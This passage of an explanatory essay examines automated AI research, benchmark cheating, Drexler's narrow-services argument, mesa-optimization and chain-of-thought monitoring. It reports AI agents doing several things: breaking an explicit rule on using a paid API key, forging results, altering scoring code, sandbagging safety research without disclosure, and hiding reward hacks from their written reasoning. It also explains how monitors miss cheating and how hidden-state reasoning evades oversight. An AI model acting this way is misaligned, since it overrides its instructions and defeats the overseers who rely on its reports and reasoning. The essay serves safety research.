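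Isolation also can't remove access to anything the task requires. PostTrainBench had to give agents a key to OpenAI's paid service because some of the tests used an OpenAI model to grade answers. The instructions prohibited using the key for anything else. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this rule and chose a different approach. By hour seven, after several failed training attempts, it used the key to generate training data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text available to the model. If that is why the agent broke the rule, a separate key that worked only for scoring would have been a better safeguard than the instruction.

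### Reading the code and the record

Inspecting the agent's code can reveal things that no score shows. A short script counted the verse numbers in the finished programs without any human judgment, because every verse number has six digits. This method works only when people know what to look for. It would miss another of Codex's patches, which depended on certain words being absent from a transcript and was tailored to one recording.

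In METR's reruns, Opus 4.8's changes made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5's made it about 1% faster. The speedrun's maintainer judged that roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were worth keeping, or about 0.9% and 0.5%. Only this review caught the brittle changes, and it relied on a person who knew the code well. One of the agents had produced about 650 variants, too many for any maintainer to review with the same care.

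A low score can also show that a model's work is poor without showing why. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research and didn't disclose that it was doing so.

Language models could do much of this reading if they were good enough at it. Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built HackBench to find out. It contains 169 complete records of agents working on 13 machine learning research tasks, and every record includes some cheating. In 41 of them, the agent cheated on its own. For the other 128, the researchers took a real record, had a language model insert cheating commands, and adjusted the later outputs to match. Artificial cases were necessary because agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, and then only in a few ways. (PostTrainBench's agents had explicit rules too, so a prohibition evidently helps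 more in some settings than in others.)

Agents can cheat by writing fake result files, adding test data to the training set or changing the scoring code to keep only the best of several runs. One agent, asked to make a language model produce text faster, returned meaningless tokens during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

The monitoring model reads a whole record and lists the commands that it thinks are cheating. The records are long, with a median of 264 commands and over a million characters, and the median record contains only one cheating command. Li and colleagues measure precision, the share of listed commands that really were cheating, and recall, the share of cheating commands that the monitor listed. They combine the two as

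$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For example, a monitor that lists the only cheating command and one innocent command has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an $F_1$ of 67%. The table shows averages over all records for four of the eight models tested.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
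| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the cheating commands in an average record, and about three in ten of the commands it flagged were innocent. A monitor that picks the wrong command may still have detected that something was wrong with the run, so these figures probably understate how often it would correctly flag a run. HackBench has no records of honest runs, so it can't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag one. The 41 natural cases may also be easier to detect than average, because the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen the records for candidates, and any cheating it missed was left out of the benchmark.

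## Does optimising for a narrow task produce a narrow system?

An agent that copies an answer file or rewrites a grader is using abilities its task doesn't require. People can watch such agents more closely, or they can try to build systems without those abilities. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that strong optimization helps with the second approach, because a system that spends effort outside its task will score worse than one that doesn't.

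Much earlier writing on advanced AI imagined a single mind-like agent with goals of its own. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes as an overview of what everyone was thinking at the time. Drexler starts instead from how people develop AI, and pictures its future as a growing collection of services, including services that build new ones. He lists architecture search among the research tasks that programs already perform, and notes that people define its search spaces. He expects people to do less of the technical work as automation spreads, and to focus more on describing tasks and judging results.

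### Drexler's argument

Drexler's central claim is that designing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. A search for a classifier of ten kinds of picture needs a menu of design options, some pictures and a compute budget, and it ends when the budget runs out. A model of world politics would not help it. The search produces a component that has no effect on the world until somebody uses it, so Drexler thinks people can guide and monitor the research from outside its main loop without slowing it down. He treats applications that act directly on the world as a separate problem.

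Drexler also argues that facts missing from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs unless it can infer them. Nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. He adds that competitive systems have to deliver results with limited time and computing power, so optimization tends to exclude abilities that the task doesn't need, and stronger optimization excludes them more thoroughly. A vision system, for example, will reliably lack the ability to prove theorems, and optimized components will have no spare time to think about world domination.

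The argument has premises. The objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and there must be a price on resources and on effects outside the task. One way to write this is that the search picks the design $a$ with the highest value of

$$S(a) - \lambda R(a) - \mu E(a)$$

where $S$ is performance on the task, $R$ is the resources used, $E$ is the size of any effects outside the task, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the prices. An ability then survives only if it adds more to $S$ than it costs. The table applies this to a classifier of animals and vehicles, with invented numbers, $\lambda = 1$ and no outside effects.

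| Ability | Gain in accuracy | Resource cost | Net value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing fur | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Kept |
| Reading the lettering on trucks | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Kept |
| Playing chess | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Removed |
| Declining to label a picture of a violin | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | Removed |

If $\lambda$ is zero, nothing in the score favors removing the chess. Several of the searches described earlier scored only accuracy, so they meet this premise only by accident, for instance when short training runs or parallel scheduling favor fast networks. Liu, An and colleagues' limit on training time is closer to a real penalty. Penalties for outside effects are rarer still. A search over a menu of cells hardly needs one, but an agent that can run commands does. The PostTrainBench agent that used a paid service without permission lost no points for it.

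### Distilling a learner

Four years earlier, Drexler (2015) had proposed a stricter version of this idea in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. MDL stands for minimum description length, the number of bits in the shortest description of something. Drexler imagines a time when AI systems can build AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and nobody can read what those systems contain. People could then ask for the smallest successor that still passes broad tests of its ability to learn, rather than the most intelligent one.

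Such a system would naturally lack vocabulary, which takes up many bits and is easy to teach later. Infants start learning without it. The system would also tend to lack plans for acting on the world, because a specific plan contains facts about particular people and places, which add length without helping the system learn. People would then teach each copy of the small learner one specialty and record what they taught it. They could restore a saved version after each task so that knowledge did not build up.

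Drexler considers the objection that a plan might be hidden inside structures the system needs. He replies that the process could build new, compact structures that do the same job, and that it can discard needless complexity without understanding it.

This reply depends on how close the process gets to the smallest possible size. A network with 10 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 160 billion bits. If the process stops within 0.1% of the minimum, up to 160 million unnecessary bits could remain, enough for 20 million characters of plain text. A harmful plan could be far shorter than that. Pressure on size removes large unneeded abilities much more reliably than small ones, and a small ability may be just as dangerous as a large one.

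Drexler also assumes that systems become able to improve AI before they become dangerous agents, or that people can go back to an earlier saved version that can improve AI but is not yet a dangerous agent. If so, distillation would never have to work on a system that was trying to defeat it. He acknowledges that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from everyday knowledge of the world, and that combining safe specialist systems could produce a risky one.

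### When breadth raises the score

In the table, the ability to read the lettering on trucks survives because it helps the classifier a little. The most important objections to Drexler are that a great many abilities survive for the same reason.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), written before Drexler's 2019 report, Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that take actions will displace those that only answer questions. One reason is economic, since an agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step. The other is that agents should be better even at answering questions, because they can learn to choose which data to study, how long to compute, which outside tools to use and how to design networks. If so, the ability to act is worth the resources it uses even on a bounded task, and penalising resource use will not remove it.

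The Dublin project gives this some support. Its agent started making progress again after people gave it access to research papers and let it edit more of the code, although they also changed its instructions at the same time. But agency comes in degrees, since Zoph and Le's controller also takes actions and learns from rewards, even though all it can do is choose layers.

Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019). Ngo calls the ideas important and well worth engaging with, but is skeptical of many of the conclusions.

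People may also want an agent to pursue an open-ended task such as earning money, for which a set of narrow services is a poor substitute. Drexler's model does not rule out such agents. He argues that general agents offer little that services cannot provide, but he wrote in 2023 that people seem likely to build them anyway.

One can accept that optimization removes whatever the score doesn't reward and still object that this includes safeguards, such as the one in the last row of the table, as well as chess. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes describes the general danger. The remedy within the formula is to include the safeguard in $S$ or count its loss in $E$, but somebody first has to think of the safeguard and find a way to measure it. Similarly, people may be losing the ability to monitor language models by reading their reasoning. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity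 is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), models that predict text better can also do more work without writing their reasoning down.

### A narrow score with broad results

Language models are the hardest case for Drexler's argument. In 2023, he wrote that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but language models showed how a single general technology could provide many services. He kept the principle that a general system can fill a focused role, since developers still adapt these models to particular tasks. He was less comfortable about agents, writing that a model trained to imitate many kinds of people could readily attempt the worst kinds of behavior, whether or not that behavior served any rational goal.

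Developers train the underlying models, called base models, on one number. Log-perplexity is the average prediction error per token:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to that token given the ones before it. If the model assigned every token a probability of 1, the result would be zero.

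OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record on this measure in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of learning to predict text. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The figures below appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the abilities are described in 杨's (2026) report for the Chinese news site DoNews, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*.

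| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later model | Solutions to a series of long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Further abilities, which nobody yet knows how to test |

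Log-perplexity changed very little, from 0.99 to 0.76. With natural logarithms, this is the difference between choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens and choosing among about 2.1. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky comments in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

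An average can hide an ability, as an invented example shows. Suppose a text contains "17 × 24 =" and the next token is 408. A model that can't multiply might spread its probability evenly over 100 plausible numbers, for an error of ln 100, or about 4.6. A model that can multiply might give 408 a probability of 90%, for an error of about 0.1. If one token in 10,000 is like this, learning to multiply lowers the average error by 4.5/10,000, or 0.00045. Predicting punctuation slightly better could lower it by the same amount, for instance by reducing the error by 0.009 on one token in 20. Learning to multiply therefore improves the score, but a person who sees only the score can't tell whether the model has learned multiplication or punctuation.

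A score that consists of a single number can therefore reward a very wide range of abilities, so choosing a narrow score is not enough to produce a narrow system. This is much weaker evidence against Drexler's argument, which requires the task to be bounded. Predicting text is not bounded in scope, because people write about nearly everything and almost any knowledge or skill helps a little. Drexler had even argued in 2019 that a safe translation system could use extensive knowledge of the world. Language models do, however, weaken his expectation that developers would mostly assemble broad abilities from narrow parts.

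A language model's breadth comes mainly from training on broad text. An architecture search can therefore use a limited set of design options and a single score, and the model that people eventually train can still acquire thousands of abilities that nobody scored. A design can also be useful well beyond the task used to select it. The NASNet search used only small pictures of ten kinds, but its cells went on to do well on 1,000 kinds of photograph, although each trained network could still only classify pictures. Whether a search produces a narrow system therefore depends on whether "system" means the architecture or the trained network, and on the data used to train it.

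### Abilities that log-perplexity misses

Prediction error is also less closely linked to ability than OpenAI's list of levels suggests. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls this error, known as pretraining loss, an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses, with ability measured by an index called AECI.

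| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained heavily to reason, both score higher on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss as one another and scores of 130, 133 and 140. (Each company measures loss on its own code, so the loss figures can't be compared between companies.)

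Mowshowitz notes that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of the progress came from later training. A change in how the models split text into tokens may also have distorted these scores. For example, suppose two models each make a total error of 270 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 270 longer ones, their average errors are 0.90 and 1.00, although they predict the passage equally well. The bits-per-byte score in Karpathy's autoresearch avoids this problem by averaging over bytes instead of tokens.

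Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a more systematic check. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compares models that predict text equally well (measured by log-perplexity) with the best open-weight models overall. He estimates that ability rose 52% as fast in the first group as in the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar for code, web pages and mixed text. Roughly half of the progress therefore didn't show up in log-perplexity, although Ivanov doesn't know whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

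Log-perplexity has recently fallen much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) use OpenAI's 13 published models to fit one straight line to the years before February 2026 and another to the months after it. The fitted rate of decline rose from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year, a 7.1-fold increase. In nine months at the later rate, log-perplexity fell by more than it would have in five years at the earlier one.

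Log-perplexity improved sharply, but METR found no corresponding break in two indices of general ability that combine many tests, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's hypothesis is that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, which log-perplexity doesn't measure. If this is right, ability can grow while log-perplexity stays flat, as happened before 2026, and log-perplexity can then improve sharply without a matching jump in ability.

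The acceleration should not be credited to architecture search, because it may have a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI repaired problems with its pretraining, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and then scaled up using spare computing power. The timing fits, since the break in METR's chart coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as the product of two years of research. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. On automated research, 杨 reports that OpenAI says AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining, and that a burst of fundamental advances could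 come as early as 2027.

### Reed's limit on internal tests

Drexler's critics fear that a search will find too much, but Tom Reed argued in May 2026 that it will find too little. He calls this outcome the "Goodhart Singularity". A company can automate its research and run it ever faster, but the gains stay limited without real-world feedback because the search improves designs against the company's internal tests.

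Earlier results show how this could happen. Liu, An and colleagues' agents raised the score on a retrieval test much more than they improved retrieval itself. MiniMax discovered a weakness in multi-step reasoning only after building a larger model. More of the earlier experiments would not have revealed it, because their tests lacked the necessary information. In Aouad and colleagues' model of learning from human comparisons, further optimization also helps little once the search has used up the feedback.

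OpenAI's record is evidence against a sweeping version of Reed's claim. Log-perplexity on a company's own code is an internal test, but models that did better on it also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for years. This is not a clear counterexample, because people rather than an automated search may have been responsible for most of the improvement. The code sample also carries a lot of real-world signal, since people wrote the code to do real jobs, and it was kept out of training. In mathematics, a program can check a proof without a real-world experiment. Reed's limit should matter most where results take months to appear or depend on what users turn out to want, and least where a correct answer is easy to verify.

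### Evidence that would separate the views

Drexler, the critics who expect broad abilities, and Reed make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run.

| Experiment | Drexler | Critics who expect breadth | Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price of computation, keep performance on a bounded task equal, and test other abilities | Most of them disappear | Many remain because they help with the task, and unscored safeguards weaken | No clear prediction |
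| Run the same search for longer, then test its designs on problems collected afterwards from real use | Gains continue on the task | Gains continue and spread to other tasks | Gains level off while the internal score keeps rising |
| Name the abilities of a model at a log-perplexity of 0.70 before anyone trains it | No clear prediction, because text prediction is not bounded | The forecasts miss important abilities | No clear prediction |

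The experiment would have to control for size, since a smaller network may lose abilities simply because it is small. Researchers could compare it with an equally small network trained on a broader task. If the two had the same abilities outside the narrow task, size would explain the loss. If the narrowly trained network had fewer, that would support Drexler. Researchers would also have to test safeguards separately from other abilities, since Drexler and the critics could both be right about chess and still disagree about whether the remaining system is safe.

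For the longer search, the new problems have to come from outside the company's existing tests, or they will miss whatever those tests miss. Askarbekuly and colleagues' second study does this on a small scale, because its held-out data were recordings from real users. Codex's very low error on the recordings it could see carried over only partly to the held-out ones. But the search ran for at most an hour, and Reed's claim is about much longer searches.

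## Could the search produce a system with aims of its own, and could people tell?

A system can have many abilities without pursuing any goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce a network that pursues a goal, and whether that goal would be the one people intended.

"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do well by an objective represented inside it. Useful behavior alone doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did all the searching. Most image classifiers don't search in this way either. A network that compares the likely results of several plans and picks the best one would be an optimizer.

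Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the training process that produced it the base optimizer. The base objective is what training rewards, and the mesa-objective is the goal of the network's own search. People write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective training arrived at that produced good results.

Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and earns one point for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things will earn the same points in these mazes, so nobody can tell from the score which one training has produced. Adding more mazes with red doors doesn't help, whether they are used for training or for a held-out test. The two agents behave differently only when a maze has a blue door and a red object elsewhere. The agent that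 aims for red things will then cross the maze as skillfully as before but stop at the red object instead of the door.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a harder case, deceptive alignment. A capable network with a different objective might work out which behavior is rewarded in training and score well for now so that it can pursue its own objective later. Testing it with blue doors would not expose that objective if the network recognized the test. They presented this as a possibility, and wrote in 2019 that systems at the time did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers.

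### When internal planning pays

Training can prepare a network for each situation in advance, or it can build a planner that works out what to do when a situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a simple model. Training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Building an internal search that supplies $x$ bits in any situation costs $f(x)$ bits, and the rest goes into preparing responses. The best choice is

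$$x^* = \operatorname{argmax}_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The table uses the invented values $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$.

| Kinds of situation ($N$) | Best internal search ($x$) | Prepared bits per situation | Total | Total with no internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A planner hardly helps when there are only two kinds of situation, but when there are twenty, training does best to put everything into the planner. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it gives a reason to expect more internal planning in networks that face varied tasks. It also supports Drexler's preference for narrow services, which Hubinger and colleagues mention as a way to make mesa-optimizers less likely.

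Their argument is less favorable to Drexler's proposal to look for the smallest system that can still learn. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more bits than a general procedure for solving mazes, so selecting for small size may favor planners. Penalizing running time should have the opposite effect, because a planner has to plan each time the network runs.

### Two nested loops

In architecture search, the base optimizer is the inner training, which sets the weights and therefore any objective the network has. The outer search can make internal planning easy, difficult or impossible through its choice of structure, but it can't set an objective.

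Networks built from Dong and Yang's cells have little room to develop aims of their own. Each network processes a picture once, keeps nothing from earlier pictures and returns a label. A search over code for an agent that acts in many environments could add a memory, or a loop that lets the network compute for longer. If training the network then produced a planner within that structure, and the planner raised the score, the search would keep the structure even though nobody had asked for planning.

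This step is an inference. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that recurrence and memory favor mesa-optimizers, but they ran no search to test this. They also suggest that searching over architectures could make mesa-optimizers more likely, because a search that designs networks for many problems can't specify the solution to each one. They compare this to DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly.

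Other features of architecture search make planners less likely to emerge. An internal search may bring no benefit until most of its parts are in place, so training that improves a network in small steps may never produce one. Short training runs make that outcome even less likely, and a limit on training time like the one Liu, An and colleagues used penalizes long loops. As a direct test, researchers could run the same outer search once on a single maze and once on thousands of different mazes, then compare how often it selects recurrence and whether the winning networks plan.

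### Wrong goals and learned plans in games

There is good evidence that a trained agent can pursue the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal. It doesn't require a mesa-optimizer, since running to the right could be a simple habit.

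Other experiments found planning inside trained networks. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the search program it normally runs with. In selected positions, a simple readout of the network's internal numbers predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering what the network had stored about that future move disrupted its choice of the current one, which suggests that it used the information.

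In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues used rewards to train a recurrent network to solve these puzzles, without building in a planning procedure. The network solved more puzzles when it had extra computing steps before its first move. Thomas Bush and colleagues later identified planned routes in the internal state of such a network and changed its behavior by editing those routes.

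The Sokoban results support part of the inference about nested loops, because inner training produced something like planning in a recurrent structure. But people chose that structure, and the plans served the goal that training rewarded. The coin agent had the wrong goal but showed no sign of planning. These experiments therefore show the two ingredients of a misaligned mesa-optimizer, planning and a wrong goal, in separate systems.

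### Language models that aim at the grader

Researchers often ask whether a language model pursues the task or the approval of whatever grades it. Højmark and colleagues point out that the two look identical whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, they train a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the grader's supposed preferences conflict with those of users or developers. They then measure whose preferences the model follows.

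Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, carried out the study with OpenAI. It reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behavior towards the grader by an average of 33% before the researchers trained it to hack rewards and 86% afterwards. This is strong evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately taught this model to hack rewards, and it doesn't show whether the model searches internally for ways to please the grader.

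Such training can have wider effects. In another experiment, a language model learned to hack its rewards in coding environments used in real model training. Once it learned to do this, its misaligned behavior increased on all six of the researchers' tests.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes the incentives behind this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns 10 points for completing a mission by breaking a safety rule and 4 points for doing what it can within the rules. A monitor catches 20% of violations and deducts 20 points for each one it catches. Breaking the rule then earns 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 points on average, so training favors it. The monitor would have to catch more than 30% of violations for training to favor following the rule, and more training may make the agent better at avoiding the monitor. Baum adds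 that an agent could learn to follow rules only in situations that resemble its safety training.

More encouragingly, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Either better aims or the conditional good behavior that Baum describes would explain this.

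### Counting possible aims

One argument for expecting wrong aims is that few objectives match what people intended, while many others would earn the same score in training, so training will probably produce one of the others.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that trained networks fail on new pictures. Dong and Yang's test set has 10,000 pictures and ten labels, so there are 10<sup>10,000</sup> ways to label it. Almost all of them are about 90% wrong, yet the best networks label about 94% of the pictures correctly. Training evidently doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the training data. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that could have had any content.

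Evan Hubinger replied that we should count the ways of building a network, giving simple ones more weight, rather than the possible behaviors. Memorizing arbitrary labels takes many bits, so this count correctly predicts that networks will generalize. The count doesn't rule out wrong aims, since "reach something red" takes no more bits to specify than "reach a door".

Belrose and Pope's objection defeats the simple counting argument. Hubinger's version avoids the objection, but nobody can yet calculate how easily a real network represents one aim compared with another. The coin agent shows that training can produce a simple wrong goal. It is only weak evidence about how likely deception is, because deception also requires a network to understand its training and act on that understanding.

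### Why written reasoning is informative

People can sometimes read a model's reasons directly, because most leading language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Apollo Research gives an example in which a model was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model wrote that nobody could know if it did, then that its use of code might be visible after all, and decided to obey. Someone who saw only its actions would not have known that it had considered whether anyone could tell.

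Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why hard problems force a transformer to write things down. Information moves up through a fixed stack of layers and can return to a lower layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom. Without writing, a network with 100 layers can therefore carry out a chain of dependent steps about 100 layers long. Writing 1,000 tokens allows a chain about 100,000 layers long, but that chain has to pass through the text repeatedly.

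Each of those passages can carry little information, since choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 16.6 bits. Models also learn from human text, so they tend to use words in their ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues conclude that, by default, people can understand the reasoning a model needs for a sufficiently difficult task.

They acknowledge that a model may write down harmless reasoning and leave out the rest, or learn to use words in ways that people can't decode. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning. The whole argument depends on an architecture in which information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through text.

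### Reasoning in hidden states

Some newer designs add another way back. One kind feeds the numbers from the top layer in again as the next input, without turning them into a word. Another kind, recurrent depth, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each token:

$$h_{i+1} = F(h_i, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_i$ is the network's internal state after $i$ rounds, and $F$ is the repeated block. Running ten layers 20 times gives 200 layers of computation but requires only ten layers' weights. If the state holds 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, up to 80,000 bits pass from one round to the next, compared with about 17 bits for a written token. These numbers have no ordinary meaning that a person could read. Korbak and colleagues warn that models of this kind might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

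Scoring a search on log-perplexity can favor hidden reasoning. The model cannot write notes between one token of the test text and the next, so any reasoning that improves a prediction must happen inside the network. Such reasoning improves the score whether or not people can read it.

The other limits on the search may matter just as much. Repeated layers reuse their weights, so a cap on the number of weights favors them, but they also take longer to run, so a cap on training time counts against them. Designs that feed the top layer's output into the next position have a further disadvantage, because the program can't process all the positions in a training text at once. These predictions follow from how the scores and designs work, and a search would have to confirm them.

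The question became practical in September 2026, before OpenAI released its Astra model. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would also make less of its thinking visible. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, identifies the technique as recurrent depth and says Astra's use of it appears limited. The reports describe a company's design choice, not the result of an automated search, but a search scored only on performance would select the same technique.

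*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organization Redwood Research, as saying that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Neuralese is a nickname for reasoning in hidden states. Greenblatt worried mainly that companies would expand the technique until models did almost all their reasoning out of sight. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, shared this concern but did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

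It may be possible to keep models' reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that makes written reasoning more useful for predicting what a model will do, including in models where it had become less useful. The researchers don't yet know how well the improvement survives further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. They are most concerned about reasoning that omits the relevant information, because no monitor can recover information that was never written down.

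### What happened when training put pressure on the reasoning

A search could add readability to its score, but rewarding reasoning that looks good is risky. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any released model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

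| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the 26% rise applied directly to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training signal, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Training pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause of the drop in mentions, though this compares only one small run of each kind.

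An outer search could create the same pressure without training on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that using a monitor to find and fix problems may put evolutionary pressure on reasoning across many training runs. Suppose 20 candidate designs misbehave, ten with readable reasoning and ten that reason in hidden states. A monitor catches eight of the first group but only one of the second. If the search discards those nine, two designs with readable reasoning and nine with hidden reasoning remain. Designs with hidden reasoning now make up 82% of the misbehaving group, up from 50%, although no individual network learned to hide anything.

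### Search and design

When written reasoning isn't available, people have to understand the network itself. Alex Flint argues that this is difficult because search, unlike design, doesn't produce an explanation along with the thing it makes.

In Flint's account, a human designer alternates between building something and dividing it into parts that people can understand. Each part comes with an explanation that is simple and accurate enough for others to rely on. For example, a programmer can use a database by thinking of rows and tables, without knowing where each bit is stored in memory. Search only builds and evaluates. Most designs that would score well have no simple explanation, and the score doesn't favor those that do.

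Flint gives the example of a neural network that sorts lists of whole numbers. It may pass millions of tests, but there will always be longer lists and larger numbers that nobody has tried. By examining its steps, a programmer can show that an ordinary sorting program works on every list. Flint therefore proposes automating design as well, so that a program builds a system and its explanation together.

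One objection is that hardly any system needs a guarantee for every possible input, and people already trust human workers without one. Another is that search can produce modular structures, as evolution did in living things. But modules alone don't explain how a system works, and biologists still don't fully understand how trees function.

A network's architecture is usually short and readable, and language-model agents can state a reason for every change, as the agent in Dublin did. But that agent chose which changes to keep based on the score, so it could keep a change for reasons unrelated to the one it gave. Even a correct account of the architecture would not explain the weights, which is where any learned aim would be.

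### Control and creativity

The problem gets harder when people want a search to surprise them. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) discuss open-ended search, which keeps producing new and varied designs instead of pursuing one fixed target. They distinguish what the experimenter wants (the ideal objective), what the algorithm rewards (its explicit incentives), and what the resulting agents pursue (their agent incentives).

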